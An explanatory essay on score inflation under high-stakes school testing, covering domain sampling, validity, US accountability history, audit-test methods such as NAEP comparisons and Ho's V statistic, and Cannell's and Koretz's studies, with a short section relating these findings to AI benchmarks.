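# Score inflation under high-stakes testing in education, and what it implies for AI benchmarks

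## What is score inflation, and why does it matter that a test is a sample?

Score inflation is the part of a gain in test scores that does not reflect a gain in the learning people take the scores to show. Suppose a state's eighth-graders score much higher in mathematics than eighth-graders did three years earlier. Some of the rise may reflect more mathematics learned, and the rest is inflation. Inflation can be zero, but in several well-studied cases it was most of the rise. Researchers in educational measurement, the study of how to build tests and interpret their results, have worked on the problem since the late 1980s. Most of their evidence is American, because the United States has attached consequences to school tests for decades and also runs a national survey that the results can be checked against.

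Results can also improve without more learning for reasons that are often confused with inflation. If a state lowers its pass mark, more pupils pass with the same scores they would have got anyway. Pass rates can mislead even when the pass mark stays the same. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard testing researcher who did much of the early work on inflation, made this point to the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008) in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*. He said that when two groups start at different levels, the change in the percentage above a mark is the wrong way to compare their progress, because it depends heavily on how many pupils in each group were near the mark.

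An easier test also raises everyone's scores, including those of pupils whose teachers changed nothing. Testing agencies try to correct for this by putting successive tests on a common scale. Inflation can happen even when the scaling is perfect, because new questions that are as hard as the old ones for unprepared pupils can still be easier for pupils whose schools anticipated them.

Grade inflation happens when teachers mark more generously over time, so the same essay earns a B in one decade and an A in the next. Standardized tests leave little room for generosity because every pupil faces the same tasks under the same scoring rules. Barring outright cheating, pupils with inflated test scores did give the right answers. The problem lies in inferring from those answers what the pupils know.

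### Forty words out of ten thousand

No test covers a whole subject, so we have to infer what people know from a small sample. Measurement researchers use the term "domain" for the whole body of knowledge and skill that a score is meant to tell us about. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, explains this with a magazine that wants to hire interns with strong vocabularies. The typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, a figure that Eduwonkette (2008), in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, takes from Koretz's book, also titled *Measuring Up*. The magazine might test 40. Words that no applicant knows, such as "vilipend", would be useless, as would words that every applicant knows, such as "bath". The useful words are ones like "feckless", which only some applicants know. The magazine has no particular interest in "feckless" itself, but uses the tested words to judge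 whether applicants know the thousands it left out.

If a pupil knows 5,000 of the 10,000 words on a list, a test of 40 words from the list might give an accurate estimate, with the pupil getting 20 right, or 50%. Suppose the teacher then drills 10 of the 40 test words. The pupil already knew 5 of them and learns the other 5, so on a retake the pupil gets 25 right, or 62.5%. The pupil now knows 5,005 words, or 50.05% of the list, but an estimate based on the new score would be 6,250 words, which is 1,245 too many.

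A pupil who spent the year reading and picked up 1,250 words from across the list would be expected to get the same 25.

| | Words known, of 10,000 | Score on the original 40 words | Expected score on 40 fresh words |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 20 |
| After drilling 10 test words | 5,005 (50.05%) | 25 (62.5%) | about 20 |
| After learning 1,250 words from across the list | 6,250 (62.5%) | about 25 (62.5%) | 25 |

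A pupil who has drilled the words on a test can score as well on those words as a pupil who can read. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing them on a fresh sample of words, and the audit tests they use to detect score inflation are based on this idea.

Drilling can raise the average of a whole group, whereas ordinary measurement error tends to cancel out across a large one. Forty words is a small sample, so luck does affect individual scores. A pupil who knows exactly half the list will score between 17 and 23 on a random forty roughly seven times in ten. If the magazine swaps "feckless" for the equally hard "parsimonious", Koretz notes, some applicants do better and others worse, but the average over a large group stays the same. If a whole school of pupils like the one above drills the same ten words, however, the school's average rises by five marks, and testing more pupils only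 measures that inflated average more precisely.

Teachers rarely see a test in advance, but they don't need to if it resembles last year's. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, argues that most large tests sample their domains sparsely and predictably, and that schools can use the predictability. He cites a count he made with Holcombe and Jennings of the mathematics standards (the state's written list of what pupils should learn) that appeared on state tests from 2006 to 2008. New York's eighth-grade test included 58% of the standards over the three years, and the Massachusetts test 90%. A New York teacher could have skipped about two-fifths of the list without lowering pupils' scores in those years.

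### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Measurement specialists use "validity" to describe how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. The same test can therefore support one conclusion well and another badly, although people, and some statutes, speak of "valid tests". Koretz gives the example of a good end-of-course statistics exam, from which you can learn a fair amount about a student's grasp of basic statistics but very little about the student's grasp of mathematics in general.

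Drilling can therefore make a conclusion drawn from a test false without changing the test. Before the drilling, the pupil's score on the forty-word test was good evidence that the pupil knew about half the words. Afterwards, the score on the same test implies that the pupil knows about five-eighths of them, which is false. As Koretz says of his own version of the example, "The 40 words were fine"; the problem was his lesson on them.

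Test developers usually collect evidence of validity when little depends on the results, and then a legislature attaches rewards or penalties to the scores. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in the field's standard handbook, accept an earlier argument by Koretz and Laura Hamilton that this evidence is not enough to justify the later use. Reliability statistics will not detect inflation either, because they measure whether a test gives consistent results, and scores can be consistently too high, like the readings from a bathroom scale that always adds three kilos.

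Teaching to the test can inflate scores even when the test covers the right things, though people often argue that it does no harm in that case. Under what education officials call alignment, the state writes down what pupils should learn, builds the test to match, and expects teachers to teach the same material. Koretz's book describes a school principal who told a Harvard audience that nobody need worry about teaching to the test in her school, because the state's test measured important knowledge. Koretz called this nonsense and wrote that "Alignment is just reallocation by another name". Reallocation means moving teaching time from untested to tested material, and whether it inflates scores depends on how much the neglected material matters. The scores in the example would be just as inflated if all forty words came from an official list of essential vocabulary.

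Koretz told Eduwonkette that alignment is clearly a good thing up to a point, because it makes goals clear. But he denies that it protects against inflation, and he argued this at length in a technical report, *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005). He points to Kentucky, whose testing program of the 1990s followed a set of standards and still produced some of the most serious inflation in the research literature.

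Kevin Carey and Koretz disagree about which domain a test's scores should represent. Carey, the policy writer whom Eduwonkette was answering, attributed the gap between state and national results to the tests covering different standards. On that view, a pupil who has mastered everything the state tests has met the goal, and a weak result on another test doesn't matter. Koretz concedes that differences in content can make two tests diverge without any inflation, but he doubts that people look at scores to learn how well pupils meet one state's standards. He imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three had different mathematics standards for years, but the employer would hardly expect three different kinds of mathematical competence. Koretz seems right about most uses of a score. Because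 the domain is disputed, anyone who claims to have found inflation has to say which domain the scores were supposed to represent.

### What makes stakes high

A high-stakes test is one whose results bring rewards, penalties or public judgement. A pupil may need to pass it to graduate, a teacher's pay or a school's survival may depend on it, or newspapers may print each school's results. A test can also be high-stakes without formal consequences, for example when a head teacher brings up the scores at every staff meeting. Koretz argues that the deciding factor is whether educators feel substantial pressure to raise scores. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and colleagues, 1991), the first empirical study of score inflation, examined a school district that published each school's results but imposed none of the sanctions that became common later. Koretz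 told the journalist Barker (2019), in *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, that a "strategy of applied anxiety" is enough. The broader claim that pressure on an indicator corrupts it is called Campbell's law.

*Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile article in Nonpartisan Education Review, disputes this way of counting. It objects to Koretz's remark that the stakes of the late 1980s were "chicken feed" next to today's. More than twenty states then withheld diplomas from pupils who failed an exam, it points out, whereas the tests that federal law now requires carry no consequences for pupils. Both sides have a point, because stakes for pupils have fallen in many places while stakes for schools and teachers have risen. The stakes for teachers matter here because teachers decide what to spend lesson time on. The article does agree that score inflation is real and common.

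### How American tests acquired consequences

For the first decades after the Second World War, American schools gave standardized tests mainly to diagnose pupils' strengths and weaknesses. In the 1970s, states began to introduce minimum-competency tests, which pupils had to pass to graduate from high school or, in some places, to move up a grade. Ho and Polikoff count at least 29 states with such requirements by the end of the decade. The pass marks were low and pupils could try many times, so the pressure was milder than the rhetoric suggested.

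In 1983 a federal commission's report, *A Nation at Risk*, complained that the minimum had tended to become the maximum and called for higher standards. The following year the Secretary of Education released a one-page "wall chart" of outcomes by state, which drew the largest press conference in the department's history. The chart carried no penalties, but state officials concluded that comparisons between states were now inevitable.

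During the 1990s, US states shifted the focus of accountability from pupils to schools. By 1999, 36 states had committed to publishing report cards on their schools, and 19 gave schools an overall rating. Sixteen had the legal power to reconstitute a failing school, and 13 gave financial rewards to successful ones.

Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act in 2001, and it made school sanctions national when it took effect in 2002. States had to set rising annual targets for the percentage of pupils scoring "proficient" in mathematics and English, ending at 100% in 2014. A school had to meet them for its pupils overall and for each sizeable group, such as low-income pupils. Repeated failure brought a public label, then a right for pupils to transfer, then paid tutoring, and eventually possible closure or state takeover. However, a school could pass without reaching the target percentage.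 Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, and a target of 75%. Under a provision called Safe Harbor, the school could pass if 5 more pupils became proficient, and under California's statistical allowances 2 more would be enough.

From 2011 the federal government granted states waivers from parts of the No Child Left Behind Act. Many states meanwhile shifted the pressure onto individual teachers by evaluating them partly on their pupils' scores. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 cut back the federal sanctions. It directed states to concentrate on the lowest-scoring 5% of schools receiving federal aid for poor pupils, high schools with low graduation rates, and schools with low-performing groups of pupils. States also had to judge schools on at least one indicator of quality besides achievement, graduation and progress in learning English.

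Throughout this period, the United States also ran the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American pupils since 1969–70. Pupils and schools gain or lose nothing from the results. Ho and Polikoff call it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because politicians and the public pay attention to the published averages. Teachers still have no direct reason to prepare their classes for it, so it is useful for checking state results.

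### Units for comparing tests

A ten-point gain on a state test may not be comparable to a ten-point gain on NAEP, so researchers convert both into effect sizes. An effect size is a difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. If the average rises from 500 to 510 on a test whose standard deviation is 50, the effect size is 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a pupil in the middle of the old distribution whose score rose by that much would move to about its 58th percentile.

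Older studies often use grade equivalents instead. A grade equivalent of 3.6 is the score of a typical pupil in the sixth month of third grade, so a drop from 3.6 to 3.1 is half a school year. In the district that Koretz, Linn and their colleagues studied, the median school scored 3.6 in vocabulary in 1990, which was about average. A third-grader with a grade equivalent of 5.0 has done as well on the third-grade test as a typical fifth-grader would, but may not know any fifth-grade material.

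### Why AI benchmarks come into it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and their customers use to compare AI models. A programming benchmark, for example, might consist of a few hundred coding problems, scored by the share that a model solves. Like a school test, a benchmark is a small sample from a large domain, and developers publish their scores and compete on them. They do so without legally set targets, just as the teachers in the 1991 study faced no formal sanctions. Education researchers have spent more than three decades checking whether gains made under this kind of pressure show up on other tests. It is uncertain how far their findings apply to AI, because training a model differs from teaching a child in ways that could make inflation worse or easier to prevent.

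## How do researchers tell inflated scores from real learning?

A pupil who has learned more mathematics should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, including one the school never prepared for. Speaking to Education Week (2008), Koretz quoted the measurement specialist Audrey Qualls as saying that pupils with real gains can cope with "unfamiliar particulars". Researchers therefore compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains on an audit test, a lower-stakes test of the same domain.

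The researcher picks the audit test, obtains scores on it for the same pupils or a comparable random sample, converts the gains on both tests into the same units, and subtracts one from the other. If a state's own test shows a gain of 0.40 standard deviations over four years and the audit test shows 0.10, the gap is 0.30. The researcher must then ask what besides inflation could have produced a gap of that size. As with the forty-word vocabulary test, gains across the whole domain should show up on a fresh sample from it. Koretz adds that the two tests must be designed to support similar conclusions.

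To detect inflation, researchers should compare gains on the state test with gains on an independent test, because schools' scores on the two can stay correlated even when state scores are inflated. Education Week (2003) reported a study by Jay Greene and his colleagues, who found that schools with high scores on state accountability tests tended to have high scores on independent tests too. Greene took this as evidence that teaching to the test had no powerful effect. Koretz replied that the dispute was about whether the gains meant anything. If three schools score 40, 50 and 60 on both tests, and two years of test preparation raise their state scores to 50, 60 and 70 while their independent scores stay the same, the two sets of scores still correlate perfectly, although the whole rise is inflation. Koretz notes that in Kentucky, the correlations between the state test and the audit test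 held steady while scores inflated severely.

### Choosing the second test

Most American audits of state tests use NAEP. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, explain why NAEP results are hard to manipulate. Teachers have little reason to try, and they can't see the questions beforehand. The federal government hires its own staff to run the sessions. If attendance in a classroom falls below 90%, those staff must hold a make-up session, so a school gains little by keeping weak pupils at home.

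NAEP has practical limits as an audit test. It reports state results in reading and mathematics for fourth and eighth grade, normally every two years, and gives no results for individual schools. It could also lose its advantage if people relied on it too heavily. Thiessen and colleagues quote the testing specialist Richard Hill, who warned in 1998 that once states see a need for higher NAEP scores, "practices will evolve that will virtually ensure gains on NAEP".

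### What the test counts and what the conclusion needs

Even a secure audit test differs in content from the test it checks, and this difference may explain some of the gap between their results. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) approach this problem in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* by treating a test as a set of "performance elements", meaning everything that influences scores or the conclusions people draw from them. Solving linear equations might be one element, and coping with multiple-choice questions another.

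Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when pupils get better at it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. The two weights can differ a lot because a test of practical length leaves things out. The National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives the hypothetical example of an eighth-grade mathematics test that covers three-quarters of the subject. Everything in the remaining quarter has a test weight of zero, and that quarter typically contains the more demanding material.

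If we treat a score as a simple weighted sum, the idea fits in one line:

Inflation = the sum, over all elements, of (test weight − inference weight) × gain on that element.

Suppose eighth-grade mathematics had only three elements, percentages, equations and graphs, and people who use the scores care equally about all three. Teachers know the state test never includes graphs, so they spend the year on percentages and equations.

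| Element | Gain (standard deviations) | Weight on state test | Weight in the conclusion | Weight on audit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Linear equations | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| Interpreting graphs | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted gain** | | **0.45** | **0.30** | **0.21** |

The state test shows a gain of 0.45, but pupils have gained only 0.30 in the subject as people understand it, so inflation is 0.15. The pupils did get better at percentages and equations, by the amounts in the table. The error is to assume that they improved as much at graphs. The state test would also miss any harm from neglecting graphs. If pupils got worse at graphs by 0.3, the state score would still rise by 0.45, while the true gain would shrink to 0.20.

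The audit test shows a gain of 0.21, which leaves a gap of 0.24 between the two tests. This gap overstates the inflation by 0.09, because half the audit test is about graphs and the conclusion gives graphs only a third of the weight. An audit test can also understate the inflation. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, it would show a gain of about 0.41, and the gap of 0.045 would be less than a third of the inflation. The gap equals the inflation only if the audit test's weights give the same overall gain as the weights in the conclusion.

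Coaching fits the same formula. If pupils learn to exploit the usual layout of a question, they improve on an element that has some weight on the test but none in the conclusion drawn from the scores, so the resulting gain is all inflation.

In practice, nobody can fill in the table. Researchers can estimate test weights from old papers, but people who use scores rarely say how much they care about graphs, and they may not agree. Score trends on two sound tests can also diverge when no one is under pressure. Koretz gives an example from Iowa in the 1970s, when scores fell nearly twice as fast on the state's eighth-grade test as for the same groups of pupils on a different test a year later. More recently, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose considerably faster on the main version of NAEP than on its separate long-term trend version.

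Gaps between low-stakes tests are usually smaller than that, so a big gap is still informative. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, conclude that simply comparing two trends is useful only when the disparity is very large. This seems right, and it means we can't learn much about any one state from a small gap.

### How pass marks and score scales create false gaps

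States usually publish the percentage of pupils who score above a pass mark, and many reports have compared changes in that percentage with changes in the percentage above NAEP's mark. The two changes can differ even when scores are not inflated. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves 7.9% of pupils above a mark set at the old average, but only 3.0% above a mark set one and a half standard deviations higher. If the state used the lower mark and NAEP the higher one, the state's gain would look almost five percentage points larger, although pupils had made the same progress on both tests.

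The direction of the trend can depend on the mark too. Thiessen and colleagues simulated two rounds of a test in which the average rose and the spread of scores narrowed:

| Pass mark | Above it in the first round | Above it in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63% | 84% |
| 700 | 26% | 26% |
| 800 | 5% | 2% |

An official could use these results to announce a triumph, a standstill or a decline, depending on the mark.

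Effect sizes avoid this problem because they use the average of all the scores. However, they assume that ten points mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, which test designers can rarely prove. Suppose two pupils at a school score 10 and 50 one year, and two others score 20 and 45 the next. The average rises from 30 to 32.5. If we square every score, all four pupils stay in the same order, but the average falls from 1,300 to 1,212.5. Whether the school improved therefore depends on the choice of scale, and we can't tell from the pupils' answers which scale is right.

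Andrew Ho, a testing statistician, has promoted comparisons that use only the order of the scores. For every possible mark, his method calculates the percentage of pupils who scored below it in each year. In the simulation, 37% of pupils scored below 500 in the first round and 16% in the second. Plotting all such pairs, with the later year on the horizontal axis, gives a curve that lies on the diagonal if the two years have identical distributions. The area under the curve is the probability that a random pupil from the later year outscores a random pupil from the earlier one. Stretching the score scale doesn't change the percentages, so the area stays the same.

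In the simulation the probability is 61%. Ho converts it into a number that people can read like an effect size:

V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

P is the probability, and Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a probability into a distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The formula includes √2 because the difference between two randomly chosen scores varies more than a single score does. A probability of one half gives a V of zero, and the simulation gives a V of 0.40. In the example with two pupils a year, the later pupil scores higher in two of the four possible pairings, so V is zero on either scale.

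Thiessen and colleagues applied the method to state and NAEP results from 2003 to 2007. They had data for 215 of a possible 600 comparisons, from 32 states. In South Carolina, for example, V for eighth-grade reading from 2003 to 2005 was +0.25 on the state test and −0.03 on NAEP. Across all states with data, the average trend between 2003 and 2005 was +0.118 on state tests and +0.034 on NAEP, and the state trend was higher in 76% of cases. Between 2005 and 2007, the averages were +0.102 on state tests and +0.062 on NAEP, and the state trend was higher in 58% of cases.

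Most states in the sample published only the percentages of students above three or four cutoff scores, so the researchers interpolated the rest of each curve. They checked the result in the 15 cases where they could also calculate an ordinary effect size for the state test. The two measures correlated at 0.73, or 0.97 without one outlier from Delaware.

Better statistics remove the artefacts caused by marks and scales, but they don't explain the remaining gap. By Koretz and Hamilton's standard, an average gap of 0.08 is too small to conclude that any particular state's scores were inflated. States with a large gap in the first period weren't more likely to have one in the second (the correlation was −0.14). Noise may partly explain this, since an unusually high state result in 2005 would widen the first gap and narrow the second.

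### Effort, exclusion and old norms

Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. A constant lack of effort doesn't distort an audit, because audits compare gains rather than levels. If pupils always score 0.2 standard deviations below their ability on NAEP, their first and last results are too low by the same amount, and the measured gain is correct. If the shortfall grows from 0.2 to 0.3, NAEP will understate the gain by 0.1.

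Pupils may also start trying harder on the state test when a state first attaches consequences to it, which raises scores without any extra learning. That counts as inflation under the usual definition, but it isn't a result of teaching to the test. It should mostly happen once, so it doesn't explain a gap that keeps widening for years. The first audit study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, also used a parallel form of the district's own test as a check.

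Excluding pupils can distort a comparison as much as effort can. If a school leaves out the weakest 5% of its pupils, and scores follow a bell curve, its average rises by about 0.11 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the average state gain between 2003 and 2005. Thiessen and colleagues note that federal law required states to test 95% of pupils while NAEP's standard was 85%, so as many as 20% could have missed one test or the other. As with effort, exclusions distort the trend only if they change between the first and last years. Researchers can check for this by comparing the makeup of the tested groups, or by using scores from pupils who took both tests.

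Older studies also had to deal with outdated norms. Commercial tests report how pupils compare with a national sample, which the publisher may have tested many years earlier. If achievement across the country has since risen by 0.2 standard deviations, an average district will appear to be at the 58th percentile. When the district switches to a test with fresh norms, it falls back to the 50th. This drop looks like evidence of inflation, even though nobody taught to either test. Researchers can correct for this by adjusting both sets of results to norms from the same year.

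Several researchers have tested these explanations against real gaps. Thiessen and colleagues cite one study that examined content in California, two that examined pupils' motivation, and one by the economist Brian Jacob that examined demographics, question formats and time limits. The researchers all concluded that the factors they examined couldn't account for the gap between state tests and NAEP. Thiessen and colleagues still don't treat a gap as proof of inflation, partly because several small differences could add up.

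An audit can also show that scores are inflated without showing why. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps reexamines data that John Cannell published in the late 1980s, when he accused educators of widespread manipulation of standardized tests. Other researchers have cited Cannell's findings as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps argues that the data instead point to cheating and lax security, and that artificial gains were, if anything, associated with the absence of high stakes. Even if he is right, the gains were still artificial, so his argument doesn't undermine the use of audits to detect inflation. But showing that high stakes caused the inflation takes more evidence than a gap between two tests.

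### Comparing questions within one test

Researchers can also check which questions within a single test pupils got better at. If pupils improved mostly on the kinds of question that teachers could predict, the overall gain is suspect. Koretz cites a 2014 study by Jennings and Bearak, who found larger gains on questions about material that had carried heavy weight in earlier years. Reallocation should produce this pattern, though it doesn't always inflate scores.

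Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*, explored a more formal version. They adapted differential item functioning, which test developers normally use to find questions that are unusually hard for one group of pupils compared with others of the same overall ability. When applied to score gains, the technique can identify questions that have become easier by more than the pupils' general improvement would predict. They tried it on NAEP's eighth-grade mathematics questions from 1990 to 2000, comparing five high-gain and five low-gain states with all the other participating states.

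Looking for inflation within a single test requires an estimate of pupils' general improvement. If that estimate comes from the same test, and preparation has made every question easier by the same amount, no question will stand out. Koretz describes the same problem in how testing agencies link one year's test to the next. Agencies repeat a small set of secret questions, called anchor items, and treat better performance on them as evidence that pupils have improved. But they choose anchor items to resemble the rest of the test, so practice on the rest helps with them too, and inflation passes into the official scale. Agencies discard anchor items whose difficulty has shifted out of line with the others, but that check fails when they have all shifted together.

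A comparison within a test is therefore most useful when the test includes kinds of questions that teachers haven't prepared pupils for, and Koretz and a colleague later proposed deliberately adding such questions to high-stakes tests. Otherwise, researchers have to ask teachers what they prepared pupils for. Koretz and Hamilton ran a pilot study of survey questions that do this. The most promising format showed teachers actual test questions, some from the high-stakes test they were preparing pupils for and some from other tests. Researchers can compare teachers' answers about particular questions with pupils' scores. If pupils improved on the material their teachers had targeted but not on equally important material, much of the gain is probably inflation.

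## What happened when one district's pupils took an unfamiliar test?

In the mid-1980s, West Virginia's third-graders ranked at the 65th percentile nationally on a commercial achievement test, and its sixth-graders at the 62nd. This surprised John Cannell, a physician in the state. In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) asked, "If West Virginia is above average, what state is below average?" The state had the country's highest share of adults without a college education, its second-lowest income per head and its third-lowest college entrance scores.

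Cannell wrote to all 50 state education departments through Friends for Education, a campaign group he led. All 32 states that tested elementary pupils statewide reported scores above the test publishers' national norm. In the other 18, where districts ran their own testing, he telephoned the largest districts, and in each state most said they were above average. Of the 3,503 districts whose results he obtained, 2,857 (82%) were above the norm. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional radio town where "all the children are above average".

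The survey was rough. States reported their results in different units, and Cannell published them without converting them. Some states were barely above the norm. Mississippi's total scores for three grades averaged 50.1 on a scale where the norm is 50. Cannell extrapolated that over 90% of all districts were above average, and checked this only in Michigan, where 35 of 40 districts were. But he found the same pattern two years later, when he repeated the survey for *How Public Educators Cheat on Standardized Achievement Tests* (1989). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*, 83% of 5,143 elementary districts and 73% of 4,501 secondary districts were above the norm. Only Louisiana and Arizona did not report inflated scores, and both had recently started using new tests.

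### Old norms, teaching to the test, or cheating

Most pupils can score above average when the average comes from a sample tested years earlier. Testing companies told Education Week in December 1987 that most of them renewed their norms every five to seven years.

The publishers' explanation was that pupils had improved since then. One of them, CTB, supported this with a study that Education Week covered in 1988. Pupils who took its test in 1987 had outscored the national sample of 1981 by 8 to 13.3 points, depending on the grade. However, CTB measured the improvement with the same test that schools had been using, so the study doesn't show whether pupils had learned more or schools had become better at preparing them for that test.

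Cannell thought the norms were wrong from the start, because the pupils in the norm samples had no special preparation and included more special education pupils than schools later tested. He pointed out that Arkansas and Oklahoma were at or above the 60th percentile in the first year they used a newly normed test. He blamed the steady rise after that on teachers who built the test questions, which didn't change, into their lessons. When Washington, D.C., replaced a 17-year-old edition of its test with a five-year-old one in 1986, elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. Newer norms would account for some of that fall, and other places changed tests without a drop in scores, including Arkansas, where scores rose. Cannell suspected that publishers had made the new editions easier.

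He also compared states by how they ran their tests. California, Maine and Wisconsin used many different forms or tested only a sample of pupils, and none reported an improvement that year. Every state that reused a commercial test without rotating the questions reported one. This fits his explanation, but the first group had only three states.

By 1989 Cannell was emphasizing cheating more, and he surveyed states about test security. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, reproduces the entry for South Carolina. The state sealed the booklets for its graduation exam and hired outside proctors, but it let teachers look at the commercial test and even get copies before test day.

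Phelps used Cannell's data to test whether security or stakes mattered more. For each state, he subtracted its advantage on NAEP from its percentile points above the norm. Wisconsin was 20.3 points above the norm and 14 points above the national average on NAEP, which left 6.3 points of apparent inflation. Apparent inflation averaged 8.9 points in states with tight security and 10.6 in states with lax security. In a regression on 20 states, those that also had some high-stakes test showed about 6.5 points less inflation than the others, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

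The same regression gives little support to the cheating explanation, because neither tight security nor rotating the questions had a detectable effect. The best predictor was a low NAEP score, but this is partly built into the method, since Phelps subtracts more from states that do well on NAEP. He admits the analysis is crude and some states may have described the security of their graduation exam rather than that of the commercial test. I would not use these data to choose between cheating and teaching to the test.

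In *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) checked Cannell's claims with a follow-up to his survey. According to *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, they found that the gains of the late 1980s were partly spurious, because independent NAEP results did not support them, and that inflation was greater in mathematics than in reading. Old norms can't explain the discrepancy with NAEP, because a real national improvement should have shown up there too.

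Lorrie Shepard, a testing researcher at the University of Colorado, asked in a 1990 article whether inflated scores came from old norms or from teaching the test. In passages that Phelps quotes, she judged that 40 of the 50 states had high-stakes testing, meaning that the media ranked schools and districts by their results. Her respondents named media coverage as the most pervasive source of pressure. She calculated that one more correct answer raised a mid-ranked pupil by 2 to 7 percentile points. At that rate, a class that had practised three of the questions could move from the 50th percentile to between the 56th and the 71st. Phelps complains that her table of possible explanations left out dishonest educators and lax security, the two explanations Cannell cared about most.

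### One district, two tests

In 1990, Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard gave pupils who did well on their usual test a different one to see how they would do, which national averages couldn't show. They reported the first results in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. The pupils were in a large, poor city district with many black and Hispanic pupils, where three-quarters of third-graders in the median school received free lunches. The researchers promised not to identify the district. One of their other main sites had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared being recognised.

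Until spring 1986 the district used a commercial test that the researchers call Test C. It then changed to Test B, another off-the-shelf multiple-choice test. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. They picked whole classes at random and compared their Test B scores with those of the rest of their schools. The chosen classes were slightly stronger on average, so the researchers adjusted the Test C results to allow for this.

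The table gives the median school's score as a grade equivalent, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade.

| Test and year | Was it the district's current test? | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 | Yes, in its last year | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987 | Yes, in its first year | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B, 1990 | Yes, in its fourth year | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C, 1990 | No | 3.83 | 3.4 |
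| Test C, 1990, on newer norms | No | 3.7 | slightly above 3.1 |

In mathematics, scores dropped by about half a school year when the district began using Test B, and by 1990 they had recovered completely. The district's own results therefore showed three years of rapid improvement, but on Test C, pupils in 1990 were four months behind the pupils of 1986. Old norms cannot explain that fall, because the test and the norms were the same both times.

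Test B's norms were seven years more recent than Test C's, so the researchers had to put Test C on newer norms to compare the 1990 results. After this adjustment, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

The median school scored 3.7 on Test B in 1987, when the test was new, and 3.7 on Test C in 1990, with the newer norms, long after the district had abandoned it. After several years of using Test B, the median school scored about six months higher on it. If pupils simply found Test B easier than Test C, they should have done better on it in 1987 too. The exact match between the two 3.7s is partly luck, because the tests had different scales and norm samples. The comparison would also be stronger if someone had given Test C in 1987, which would have shown the gain on both tests over the same three years.

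The gap varied a lot between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower. Five did better on Test C, by three months at most. One school's median on Test B was 8.4, far above the 5.1 of the best school on Test C. Test B's scale stretched high scores, which explains some of this difference, but the top schools had also pulled further away each year.

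A school's fall on Test C had almost no relation to its share of minority pupils or of pupils receiving free lunches, although the researchers had expected more inflation among low-scoring minority pupils. Scores did tend to fall further in schools whose minority enrolment grew, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.31. But minority enrolment barely changed on average, so it can't explain the overall decline.

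### The same pupils on two tests

About 750 pupils in 34 schools took both tests in 1990, so the score gaps can't be due to testing different groups of pupils. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C, a difference of seven months in grade equivalents. In vocabulary, the median pupil was at the 48th percentile on Test B and the 35th on Test C, but the difference was only two months in grade equivalents because the two tests convert scores differently.

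Pupils might have scored lower on Test C because it didn't count and they didn't try. To check, the researchers gave roughly 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the district's own testing. The parallel form didn't count either. The median mathematics score was at the 78th percentile both times. The median fell from the 57th to the 55th percentile in reading and rose from the 61st to the 63rd in vocabulary. All the differences were within one month in grade equivalents, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain a gap of seven months.

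The researchers also wrote an alternate test that covered the same content as Test B but used open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Such questions are harder for everyone, so a lower raw score would not by itself show that Test B scores were inflated. To account for this, the researchers gave both tests in two other districts that did not use Test B for accountability, one of which had low stakes. If pupils at the 60th percentile on Test B in those districts typically got 25 marks on the alternate test, then 25 marks would also count as the 60th percentile in the study district.

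After this conversion, pupils in the study district were 15 percentile points and seven months lower on the alternate test in mathematics. The gap was almost the same size as the one on Test C, which different pupils took. I find this the study's most persuasive result, because the alternate test had the same content as Test B. But it depends on the conversion working equally well for a very poor district. If the district's pupils were weaker at open-ended questions for some other reason, such as limited English, part of the gap would not be due to test preparation.

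### The reading results

The reading results are harder to interpret. The median school's score fell by eight months when the district introduced Test B, and its score on Test C was four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. Both falls were at least as large as those in mathematics. Yet in 1990 the median school did very slightly better on Test C than on Test B. The median pupil had a grade equivalent of 3.4 on both tests, but was at the 42nd percentile on Test B and the 38th on Test C.

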